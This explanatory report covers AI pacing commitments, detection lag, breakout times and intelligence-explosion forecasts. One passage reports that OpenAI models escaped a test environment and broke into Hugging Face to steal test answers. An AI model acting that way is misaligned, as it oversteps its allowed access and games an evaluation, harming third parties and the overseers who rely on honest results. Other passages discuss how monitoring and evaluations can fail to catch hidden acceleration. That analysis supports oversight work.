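# Can rivals detect an AI research breakout in time to respond? Detection lag and conditional commitments

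## What is a conditional commitment, and why does timing matter?

A conditional commitment, in AI policy, is a promise to restrain AI development, or to act in some other way, depending on what rivals do. Most such promises concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, which only a small number of companies can build. During 2026, the leaders of several of those companies said they would accept a slower pace if others did too. Whether such a promise can hold depends partly on trust, and partly on how long a breach goes unnoticed and how far the violator gets in the meantime.

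Suppose two companies, A and B, have models of about equal strength. In January, each announces that it will stop training more capable models for as long as the other does. In March, B's managers quietly change their minds and start using B's best model to design a better one. They run the work on computers B already owns and keep selling the old model to the public. From outside, B looks just as it did in February, so A continues to hold off on training.

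B's move is a breakout, in which a developer or state advances at full speed, secretly or suddenly, while others hold back. If B keeps going, it eventually gains a decisive lead, one so large that no later response can restore A's position. The time from March to that point is the breakout time. A's detection lag runs from the start of the breakout until A has evidence it is ready to act on. Its response delay runs from then until its response takes effect, whether A resumes its own training or persuades a government to step in.

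The breakout time might be short because B's model can do much of the work itself. Automating AI research means having AI systems write the code and run the experiments needed to build their successors, and eventually decide which experiments are worth running. In the limiting case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, a system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, as of May, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the essay, did not think recursive self-improvement had arrived, and they still found people well ahead of Claude at choosing goals. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), judged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that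 AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

The speed-up that matters for timing is how many times faster AI capability advances than it did before AI did much of the research. Code output is a poor measure of this. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks that figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, let alone the gain in how fast its models improve.

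### Matching, triggered and release commitments

A and B each committed to hold back as long as the other does. Anthropic's June essay contains the closest thing to such a commitment from a real developer. The company wrote that it expects it would slow down or pause if systems existed for checking that others had really stopped, and if other developers at or near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable ...". Saying that it "expects" to do this is weaker than promising to. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei later said he would back a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China.

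To keep a matching commitment safely, A needs continuous evidence that something is not happening, either at B or at any other company that could take B's place. That evidence is hard to get because training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, as Anthropic points out, and whoever continues in secret while others pause could inherit the lead. Anthropic also distinguishes detectability from verifiability and treats detectability as the lower standard. Roughly, detection means A notices when B has cheated, while verification means A can confirm that B has not. A matching commitment calls for verification, and Anthropic doubts that even detection will be easy.

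In a triggered commitment, A promises to act when B crosses a threshold. The act can be something other than restraint. For example, a government might promise to tighten export controls once a rival's models can do a stated share of AI research unaided. A has to observe a single event rather than check for an unbroken absence, but the event takes place inside B, in a model B may never have released, and the two sides must have agreed beforehand how to measure it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has called for "shared measures for tracking progress toward recursive self-improvement", as reported in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). A trigger of this kind could hardly work without such measures. Amodei's September essay also contains a trigger, though he does not use the word. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead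 over China, because past that point Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Somebody therefore has to know how large the lead is and notice when it has gone.

Under a release commitment, party A is freed from its promise if party B defects. A then needs evidence of defection strong enough to justify leaving, and errors in either direction are harmful. A false alarm ends a bargain that was working, and a party that already wants to leave has an incentive to treat weak evidence as strong. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes a release in its own strategy. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) proposes that developers pause first and resume only if talks with China on a slowdown deal, such as the group's Plan A, fail and Beijing seems set on racing.

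One agreement can contain all of these. For example, A's promise to B starts as a matching commitment in January and becomes a release on the day A can show what B did in March.

### From the act to an accepted violation

That day arrives only after several separate things have happened, and each takes time. The durations below are invented.

1. The act. B restarts its research in March, and the clock starts.
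2. A visible sign. Something changes that an outsider could in principle perceive, such as a jump in electricity use, an odd order for chips, or a product that improves faster than it should. A careful B might hold this off for two months.
3. Collection. A sign that nobody records is worth nothing to A. Somebody has to be watching the right building or talking to the right employee, and then pass the information on. Allow a month.
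4. Interpretation. Extra electricity is consistent with a secret training run and also with a busy quarter for B's existing chatbot, since both use the same kind of chips. Analysts need another month to rule out the innocent explanation.
5. Agreement that it is a violation. B denies everything, or says that what it did was safety research, which the deal allowed. A's board, its lawyers and perhaps an allied government must all accept the finding before anyone acts on it. That takes one more month.

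The detection lag in this example is five months, and the last two pass after A already has the raw evidence. People who think of detection as a satellite photograph or a whistleblower's email tend to overlook those two months. Step five, the final step, could go on indefinitely without an adjudicator, and Anthropic says a credible pause must specify who adjudicates, as well as what triggers the pause and what lifts it.

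An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how long interpretation can take. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an internal test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face spotted and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. OpenAI needed those days to work out what its models had been doing, even with full access to its own systems. A rival would be in a much worse position, because it would be looking from outside at a company with something to hide.

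### The timing test

A conditional commitment can do its job only if

detection lag + response delay < breakout time.

Another way to put it uses the response window, which is breakout time minus response delay: the longest detection lag that still permits a timely answer. (Nuclear inspectors work with a similar comparison, between the time they need to notice a diversion of material and the time a state needs to make a bomb from it.)

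Suppose that a decisive lead is 24 months of progress at the pre-automation pace, that A makes no progress while B advances, and that A's response takes three months to have an effect. If B's speed-up is 2, B covers those 24 months of progress in 12, so the breakout time is 12 months. A needs five months to detect the breakout and three to respond, so the commitment passes with four months to spare.

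If the speed-up is 4 instead and nothing else changes, B needs only six months. A's response still arrives in month eight, two months too late, so the commitment fails.

Doubling the speed-up halved the breakout time, but it cut the response window from nine months to three because the response delay stayed the same. At a speed-up of 8, the breakout time is three months and the window is zero. A would then be too late even if it detected the breakout immediately, so spending on better detection would not help unless A also found a way to respond faster. These figures assume a constant speed-up. If each of B's new models is a better researcher than the last, the speed-up grows during the breakout, so the breakout time is shorter than the initial speed-up suggests and A has less time to respond.

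Two measures affect different terms of the inequality. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, and who might see the act itself without waiting for signs of it to appear outside the company. A waiting period is a set time during which a new frontier model may not be used to improve its successors. It lengthens the breakout time only while B respects it, and a company in the middle of a secret breakout may not.

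The test also matters before anyone cheats. In the first example, B knows that A will respond with months to spare, so B would lose the agreement and gain little from a breakout. In the second, B has no reason to fear A's response. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but a company that slows down alone risks defeat. In a one-time prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the game repeats, each can respond to a defection in the next round, and that prospect can keep both honest. But if a breakout succeeds before anyone can respond, there is no next round. If A suspects that B could achieve this, A may refuse the deal in January or cheat first.

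### Who proposes conditional restraint

Anthropic's June essay called for systems that would let frontier developers confirm that others around the world had stopped or slowed, and that no bad actor was secretly using the slowdown to jump ahead. OpenAI took a different position that same week, arguing that no one company should decide the pace and that democratic governments must set the rules (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*).

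On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support work with other countries on technical and institutional means of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatories a day later, a little under half of them from Anthropic, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text. The programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories wanted the option to slow down, which they said they lacked because competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they promised nothing about their own conduct.

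Amodei's essay of 12 September set out three steps:

- Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company gives a team of outside assessors ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei calls this the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others.
- Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this raises legal difficulties and would need government support.
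- Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the later two steps are really conditional. For the global step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They ranged from a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, through testing before release, up to a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He argued that going from extremely fast to only somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage. That may be right, but a speed limit is harder to police than a halt. Any large training run violates a halt, whereas under a speed limit A has to measure B's speed from outside and then win an argument about whether it was too fast. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht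 (2026) complained in November that no one knows what pacing means or how to put it into practice. Amodei returned to the subject that month with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the September essay within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued the same day that a slowdown simply lets adversaries without such scruples catch up. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also rejected a coordinated slowdown. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, that there was "zero chance" of one because Musk would never slow down, let alone China. Musk's endorsement three months later is only slight evidence against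 that forecast, since agreeing with an essay is much easier than idling a data centre.

The objection that rivals will not reciprocate combines two claims. The first is that China or Meta will never agree. That is a reason not to slow down alone, but it hardly counts against a matching commitment, under which A does nothing until B moves. It does invite Giansiracusa's other suspicion, that Anthropic's call was never genuine, because a company can safely promise anything on a condition it expects nobody to meet. The second claim is that rivals will agree and then cheat, which is a claim about detection lag and breakout time, whether or not the critic expresses it in months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute start from much the same distrust, and they put verification at the centre of the agreement they propose for a coalition led by the United States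 and China.

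## How quickly could automated AI research open a decisive lead?

The example's speed-ups of 2, 4 and 8 were invented. A real developer's speed-up would depend on a feedback loop in which better models do more of the research and the research yields better models. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, credits the mathematician I. J. Good with the idea that the smarter AI gets, the faster it can make itself smarter. Researchers call the extreme version of this loop an intelligence explosion.

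### How the loop works

Company B starts with a model that writes good code. Its researchers give the model a goal, such as getting the same performance from fewer chips. The model proposes changes, writes the code for them and runs small experiments. Someone decides which results are worth keeping, and B puts those changes into its next big training run. The resulting model is more capable, needs less compute to run, or both. B can then use more or better artificial researchers in the next round without buying more chips.

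As long as people do part of this work, the loop can't go much faster than they do. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how their part shrinks. Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that could replace a project's whole coding staff. At this stage people still choose the research directions, pick the experiments and interpret the results, skills the group calls "research taste". The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human in taste. Human researchers are then obsolete, and the loop runs without them. If it gets far enough, it produces superintelligence, which the group defines as a system that beats the best humans at virtually every cognitive task by twice as much as those humans beat the median professional.

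Automating the coding helps only up to a point. Once code is nearly free, B's researchers, human or artificial, spend their time waiting for chips to run experiments on. Better taste still helps then, because a company that can afford 100 experiments a month learns more if it picks the right 100. For that reason the AI Futures Project expects taste to matter more than coding in the fastest takeoffs. ("Takeoff" here means the stretch from automated coding to superintelligence.)

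Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, writing for the research organisation Forethought, treat this loop in AI software as the classic route to an intelligence explosion. Other routes depend on new chips and new factories. In Forethought's podcast discussion *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss why the software route would be faster and harder to govern. It would also be harder to detect, because a rival can photograph a chip factory but not a better training algorithm.

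### When progress accelerates

Let x stand for the quality of B's AI software, meaning how much capability B gets out of a fixed stock of chips. A simple equation for the loop is

growth rate of x = c × x^(a − d)

where c sets the starting pace. The exponent a measures how much better software adds to research. If doubling x doubles the useful research B gets done, a is 1. If B's artificial researchers have to queue for chips, doubling x yields less than twice the research, and a is below 1. The exponent d measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With d at 1, each doubling of x takes twice as much research as the doubling before it.

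Progress accelerates if a is larger than d. Suppose B's first doubling takes four months. If a − d is 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and B completes five in 11 months. If a equals d, every doubling takes four months, and five take 20 months. If a − d is −0.5, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last, and five take 45 months. The three cases look identical at the start, which partly explains why people who study the same evidence disagree so much.

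New chips can sustain a loop that would otherwise slow down, because they let B do more research at any given x. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the intelligence explosion stalls and the company reaches superintelligence only after adding more computing power. In others, the company goes from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in months.

The accelerating case can't continue for ever. With a − d at 0.5, the equation makes x infinite after about 14 months. Real companies would be limited first by the time it takes to train each new model, and later by how efficient software can get. The AI Futures Project's model left out training time until *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added it, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

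Nobody has measured a and d well. Davidson and co-author Tom Houlden work mainly from past trends in efficiency, meaning how much less computing AI systems have needed to reach the same performance. The AI Futures Project prefers to estimate how fast AI research taste is improving and compare that with how fast ideas get harder to find. Forethought's researchers also disagree among themselves about where the ceiling is. One estimate extrapolates from a known relation between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. It implies that the ideal brain would be as small as a honeybee's and learn for a million years, which Tillman understandably doubts. AI companies hold much of the data that would settle these questions.

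### What the forecasts say about speed

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask 18 people how likely it was that AI progress would speed up threefold, so that some two-year period before 2029 would contain as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Eight had experience of forecasting AI, and ten were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in general forecasting. The two organisations defined progress as growth in effective compute, which is how many times more computing power a developer would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms. For example, a company that doubles its computing power and halves the computing its algorithms need has made a fourfold gain.

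The median answer was 20% among the AI forecasters and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training run, was the part most likely to speed up, and neither expected the supply of chips to accelerate much. The superforecasters raised their median to 18% when asked to assume that AI systems outdid human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, while the AI forecasters raised theirs only to 20.5%. Under the stronger assumption that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the AI forecasters put the probability above 50%, but some superforecasters remained doubtful.

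The sample of 18 is tiny, and on some questions the answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The answers also date from August 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR has since estimated that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, which makes a threefold speed-up less far-fetched than it was when the 18 answered.

The AI Futures Project forecasts the length of a takeoff instead of its speed. In December 2025 Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three years. The project's model alone had produced 26% and 43%. Lifland raised the figures because the model leaves out automation of chip design and manufacturing, and because a company with unlimited artificial labour could shift to research that needs fewer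 experiments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, called the model the best of its kind but trusted it less on takeoff speed than on dates. In the August update Brendan Halstead gave a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would prevent any takeoff from taking less than six months.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* assumes, for illustration, that it takes a year and a half at full speed to get from an automated coder to an AI that outdoes top human experts at nearly everything. The group's best-known scenario, AI 2027, is faster and fits the whole takeoff to superintelligence into 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found real progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would stretch the takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised the figure to about 75%.

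By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues were much more alarmed. They calculated that if METR's estimates for Anthropic are right, AI's contribution to the acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This depends heavily on one measurement. METR would not be surprised by any speed-up at Anthropic between 1.3 and 3, and at the low end of that range the five-month gap would probably shrink to almost nothing.

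Forethought's broadest estimate is based on the supply of researchers. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends increase the number of AI workers that can be run at that ability 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. If the trends last until AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would then grow much faster, and Forethought expects a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

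That is a speed-up of more than tenfold, but it applies to technology in general and assumes that new chips keep arriving. Subjects that need mostly thought or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, would move faster than average, and drug development would move more slowly. Progress also doesn't increase in proportion to effort. If 25 times as many researchers share the same chips, B may make little extra progress because the researchers have to wait their turn to use them.

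### The dispute over bottlenecks

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the probability of a software-only explosion within three years at 10–20% in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast recorded with Erdil and Kokotajlo (Patel, 2026). Erdil means that AI would keep making research more efficient through many orders of magnitude, with a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed data, until a company got something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to give that high credence, and puts the median date for full automation at 2040. Kokotajlo puts the probability of the explosion above 50%, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

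Chips are the obvious constraint. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds demand for AI output growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce it, so B loses sales when it uses computing power for its own research. B may well accept that loss in a breakout, but it still has to divide a fixed number of chips among running artificial researchers, testing their ideas and training the next model.

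Some ideas also take a lot of compute to test. Tillman and Davidson discuss algorithms that pay off only at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An artificial researcher with a small experiment budget might try such an idea, see no benefit and discard it. Giving B a million more such researchers would not help much if they couldn't run large experiments.

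Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted Erdil and Kokotajlo, used to expect slower progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its rapid progress in mathematics. AI systems do best where they can check their own answers. Patel argues that AI research is such a field, because one can test whether a new training recipe produces a better model. He also argues that progress in AI has required little new theory, so persistence and skill at combining ideas from neighbouring subjects would achieve a lot. His example is again the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented two years earlier from existing ideas.

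The transformer is therefore evidence for both sides. Large numbers of automated researchers working without rest would probably have thought of it earlier, but it is unclear whether they would have recognised its value on a small budget. Patel's argument shows that AI research has answers a machine can check, but not that the checks take little compute. The analogy with mathematics is weakest here, because a computer can check a proof with almost no compute, while testing a training method may take a large share of a company's chips.

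Others object that a measurable goal can be the wrong goal. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers one such critic, Cindy Wu, who argues that somebody must first define a measure that a model can't game and build the data and test environments to go with it, and that this is most of the work. Patel replies that good general measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel's team also compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data improved mainly through filtering and the generation of synthetic data. Ordinary machine-learning researchers do both, so a machine that could do their job could presumably do both too.

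Kokotajlo argues that many of the bottlenecks will go away once research speeds up. For instance, current models learn inefficiently from data, but research can fix that. Davidson also thinks that neither a shortage of data nor AI that performs well only in the laboratory would stop an explosion. These replies address the data bottleneck better than the chip bottleneck. Better algorithms can make do with less data and reduce the compute each experiment needs, but the loop has to deliver those savings faster than the compute needed to test new ideas grows, which is again the a − d question.

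The disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo matters less for a conditional commitment than it seems to. Even on Erdil's numbers, an agreement that fails whenever the loop is strong would have roughly a 10–20% chance of failing for that reason within three years. Patel reports that the two men don't consider their difference very large either, and agree that the situation calls for a plan.

### From speed to breakout time

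Suppose that a lead of L months of ordinary progress is decisive. B runs at s times the ordinary pace and A at q times, and they start level. Each month B gains s − q months on A, so

breakout time = L / (s − q).

With L at six months, the formula gives the following breakout times.

| B's speed (s) | A at ordinary pace (q = 1) | A paused (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 2 months |
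| 10 | 0.67 months | 0.6 months |

Pausing halves the time A has to catch B if B's speed is 2, but shortens it by only about two days out of twenty if B's speed is 10. Pausing therefore adds the most danger, compared with continuing at the old pace, when B is only moderately fast. If B is very fast, A has little time whether or not it pauses.

A may speed up too, because it also has AI researchers. If B runs at 3 and A at 2, the breakout takes six months, just as it would at speeds of 2 and 1, because adding the same amount to both speeds doesn't change how fast B gains on A. The time also depends on any existing lead. If B starts two months behind, it has to gain eight months instead of six, and if it starts two months ahead, it has to gain only four.

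Applying the same formula to the forecasts above requires some caution, because the forecasters were not describing a secret breakout. Patel expects automated research to compress the progress between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one year. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so that is about six years of progress in one, and B would gain six months of progress on a paused rival in one month. Erdil's forecast of ten years of progress in six months is a speed of 20, at which B would make the same gain in nine days.

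Assuming constant speeds is a simplification that usually overstates how long rivals have to respond. If B starts at 2 and doubles its speed every three months, a paused rival has 2.3 months instead of three, and a rival at ordinary pace has 3.1 months instead of six. A slow start is most misleading when the decisive lead is large. In the earlier example with a 24-month lead, the same doubling would cut the breakout time from 12 months to under six.

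The lead can also level off. Suppose B starts at speed 3 while A stays at 1, but B's easy gains run out and its excess speed halves each month. The lead then levels off just short of three months and never reaches six. The bottlenecks sceptics describe would look like this from the outside, and for the first few weeks A could not distinguish this pattern from the start of an explosion.

### What would make a lead decisive

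The six-month figure in the table is an assumption that the forecasts don't settle. Some evidence suggests it is too low for recent models. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead noted in August that the best Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and that the true gap was arguably larger. The Chinese companies are still competing despite that gap. The value of a lead depends on what the leader's models can do that the follower's can't, and that changes as capability rises.

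A cyber advantage is the easiest to picture. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, are withholding their methods, and say there is no immediate threat. Two days before the statement, as the first official warnings came out, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #197* that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences if American companies did not have a large lead. A government that made such a discovery and kept it secret might read its rivals' communications, or get into the systems they would need for a response. But the two companies found weaknesses independently at about the same time, so whichever was ahead can't have been the only one to know of such weaknesses for long.

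Military advantage usually takes longer, because someone has to build the weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists drone swarms and new biological weapons among the technologies that faster research could bring. It also describes a twentieth century that runs ten times as fast, with only three months between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima. Even a monopoly on a weapon is decisive only if the leader is willing to use it to stop the others. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

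A lead could also become decisive by sustaining itself. If A detects the breakout, resumes research and follows exactly the path B took, three months behind, the gap in capability will still grow as long as progress on that path is accelerating. A three-month delay equals six months of ordinary progress when research runs at twice the normal speed, and thirty months when it runs at ten times the normal speed. Money may also help the leader stay ahead. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, discusses how those two companies could end up with most of the world's usable computing power, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. The two speakers could not settle whether anything would counter this centralisation.

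Knowledge does leak, though. *How to pace the US frontier* describes how Chinese developers benefit from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, and from theft of algorithms and models. Both raise q when s goes up, so B's progress also helps its rival, and the breakout takes longer than the table suggests. How much longer depends on how secretive B is. Distillation works on models that B lets outsiders use, and a company in a secret breakout would keep its best model to itself. Theft would still be possible, at least for a rival with good spies.

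Slow deployment is the other main reason to doubt that a few months would be decisive. The superforecasters in METR's pilot study gave less than a 0.5% chance to each of the extreme events they considered, such as world energy use doubling within a year. Their estimates barely changed when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration of AI. They cited technical and physical barriers and the likelihood that people would intervene. The AI forecasters disagreed, with medians all above 18%. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to fold laundry with robot hands at roughly human speed, which would be impressive but far short of an automated arms industry.

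If B has to manufacture things to use its advantage, L may be several years of ordinary progress, and even a fast breakout would leave A some time to respond. But B could exploit a vulnerability in A's networks on the day B found it, without manufacturing anything.

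## How long does an acceleration inside a company stay hidden?

Outsiders usually judge company B's progress by the models it sells, and these reveal an acceleration late for two reasons. B's staff use a new model for some time before customers can, and a change of pace doesn't stand out from ordinary variation until B has released several models.

### From internal use to release

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Even then, only selected organisations could use it. The model could speed up the staff's work from February, so it makes sense that Anthropic marks internal access and release separately in the chart of code output in its June essay.

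The announcement came with a jump in capability. Anthropic's best benchmark score rose as much in about two months as it previously had in eight. An outsider who extrapolated from the company's public models in late March would have underestimated its capability by around six months of progress. That matches the lead assumed to be decisive in the table above, although this gap is measured against Anthropic's own trend, not a rival's capability.

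OpenAI's models of last summer stayed hidden for longer. OpenAI began training one experimental model on 7 May and another on 11 June, according to the timeline Willison (2026) pieced together in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* from a talk OpenAI gave in August. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its own pre-release models had broken into Hugging Face (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). That was 75 days after the first training run began and 40 days after the second, and without the break-in OpenAI might not have mentioned the models. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the model behind much of the activity as "internal-only". If a company never releases a model, there is no release date from which to measure a gap.

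Early access gives outside testers a new model only slightly sooner than the public. METR (2026) could use Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before its release, so Anthropic must have had a working version at least two weeks before the public did.

The gap in capability can be smaller than the gap in dates suggests. METR later published a graph that includes several of Anthropic's unreleased models. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) noticed that two of them have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. The two unreleased models may be different versions of the public ones.

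All these gaps occurred at companies that wanted to sell what they had made. A company keeping a breakout secret would not have that reason to hurry, so six weeks is closer to a minimum than to a typical gap.

### Why a change of pace takes time to see

Even if outsiders could see B's new models straight away, they would still have to work out whether one good model means the company has sped up. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 1.17 points a month. If B doubles its pace, the gap between its scores and the old trend grows by 1.17 points each month.

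Real models scatter around the trend, though. If the scatter is about 3 points (an assumed figure), a model 3 points above the line is unremarkable, and a careful analyst would wait for a gap of about 6 points. At 1.17 points a month, that gap takes about five months to develop.

The table below shows the results of the same calculation for other speeds. For the breakout times, we again assume that six months of ordinary progress is decisive and that A continues at the ordinary pace.

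| B's speed-up | Extra points per month | Months until B is 6 points above trend | Breakout time in months | Days left for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.35 | 17 | 20 | 87 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 5.1 | 6 | 26 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 2.6 | 3 | 13 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 3 |

The faster B moves, the sooner A can detect it and the sooner B wins. A can't see the departure until B has gained six points, which is about five months of ordinary progress. By then, six-sevenths of the breakout time has passed, whatever B's speed. The fraction is the same in a mutual pause, though the analyst would compare B's scores with a flat line instead of a rising one.

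The result depends heavily on how large a decisive lead is. If a decisive lead is 24 months of ordinary progress and B progresses at twice the ordinary rate, A has about 19 months left after the signal appears. Less scatter would also help. Fitting a line through several models still takes months. Even if the analyst knows the old trend exactly and B releases a model every month, it takes about four models to establish a doubling with similar confidence. If B releases one every two months, it takes three models, or six months.

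A single high score, like Mythos Preview's, could come from a permanent speedup at the company or from training one unusually large model, after which progress returns to its old rate. The second explanation was a serious possibility for Mythos because it belonged to a new and larger class of model than Opus, Anthropic's previous best. Anthropic might also have tuned its models to the benchmarks it uses itself. Only results from later models could show which explanation was right.

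Aggregates are no easier to interpret. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needed to speed up for this to happen. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the overall growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total increased.

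Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, found strong evidence of faster progress in three of the four measures it examined. The best fit used one trend for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for all other models. The reasoning trend was two to three times as steep. Several other curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Without one, an analyst who knows that progress has sped up still can't say how long A has left.

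### Tests that run out

The estimate of five months also assumes that the tests keep working as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping them working is becoming a problem. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

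To measure a time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails and an estimate of how long they take people. A 27-hour task takes a skilled person more than three working days, and METR needs many such tasks. At the current rate of progress, a new set that could measure horizons of up to 108 hours would become too easy in just over seven months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models already match or beat the skilled people METR tested, so human performance is no longer the top of the scale. That leaves work that is hard to score, where evaluators have to rely more on judgement.

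METR's checks on individual models show the same change. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. It concluded that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend, based partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic. Three months later, METR assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly from what the company supplied (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff) and used its own tests as a supplement.

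A cheating company would control the evidence most useful to a rival. Anthropic has no simple way to detect an acceleration either. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score too near the top for the tests to separate them. A saturated test understates the newest models' abilities, so an acceleration can look like steady progress.

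Public measurement also depends on evaluators having time. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, because its capacity is limited, it may measure a new model late or not at all.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

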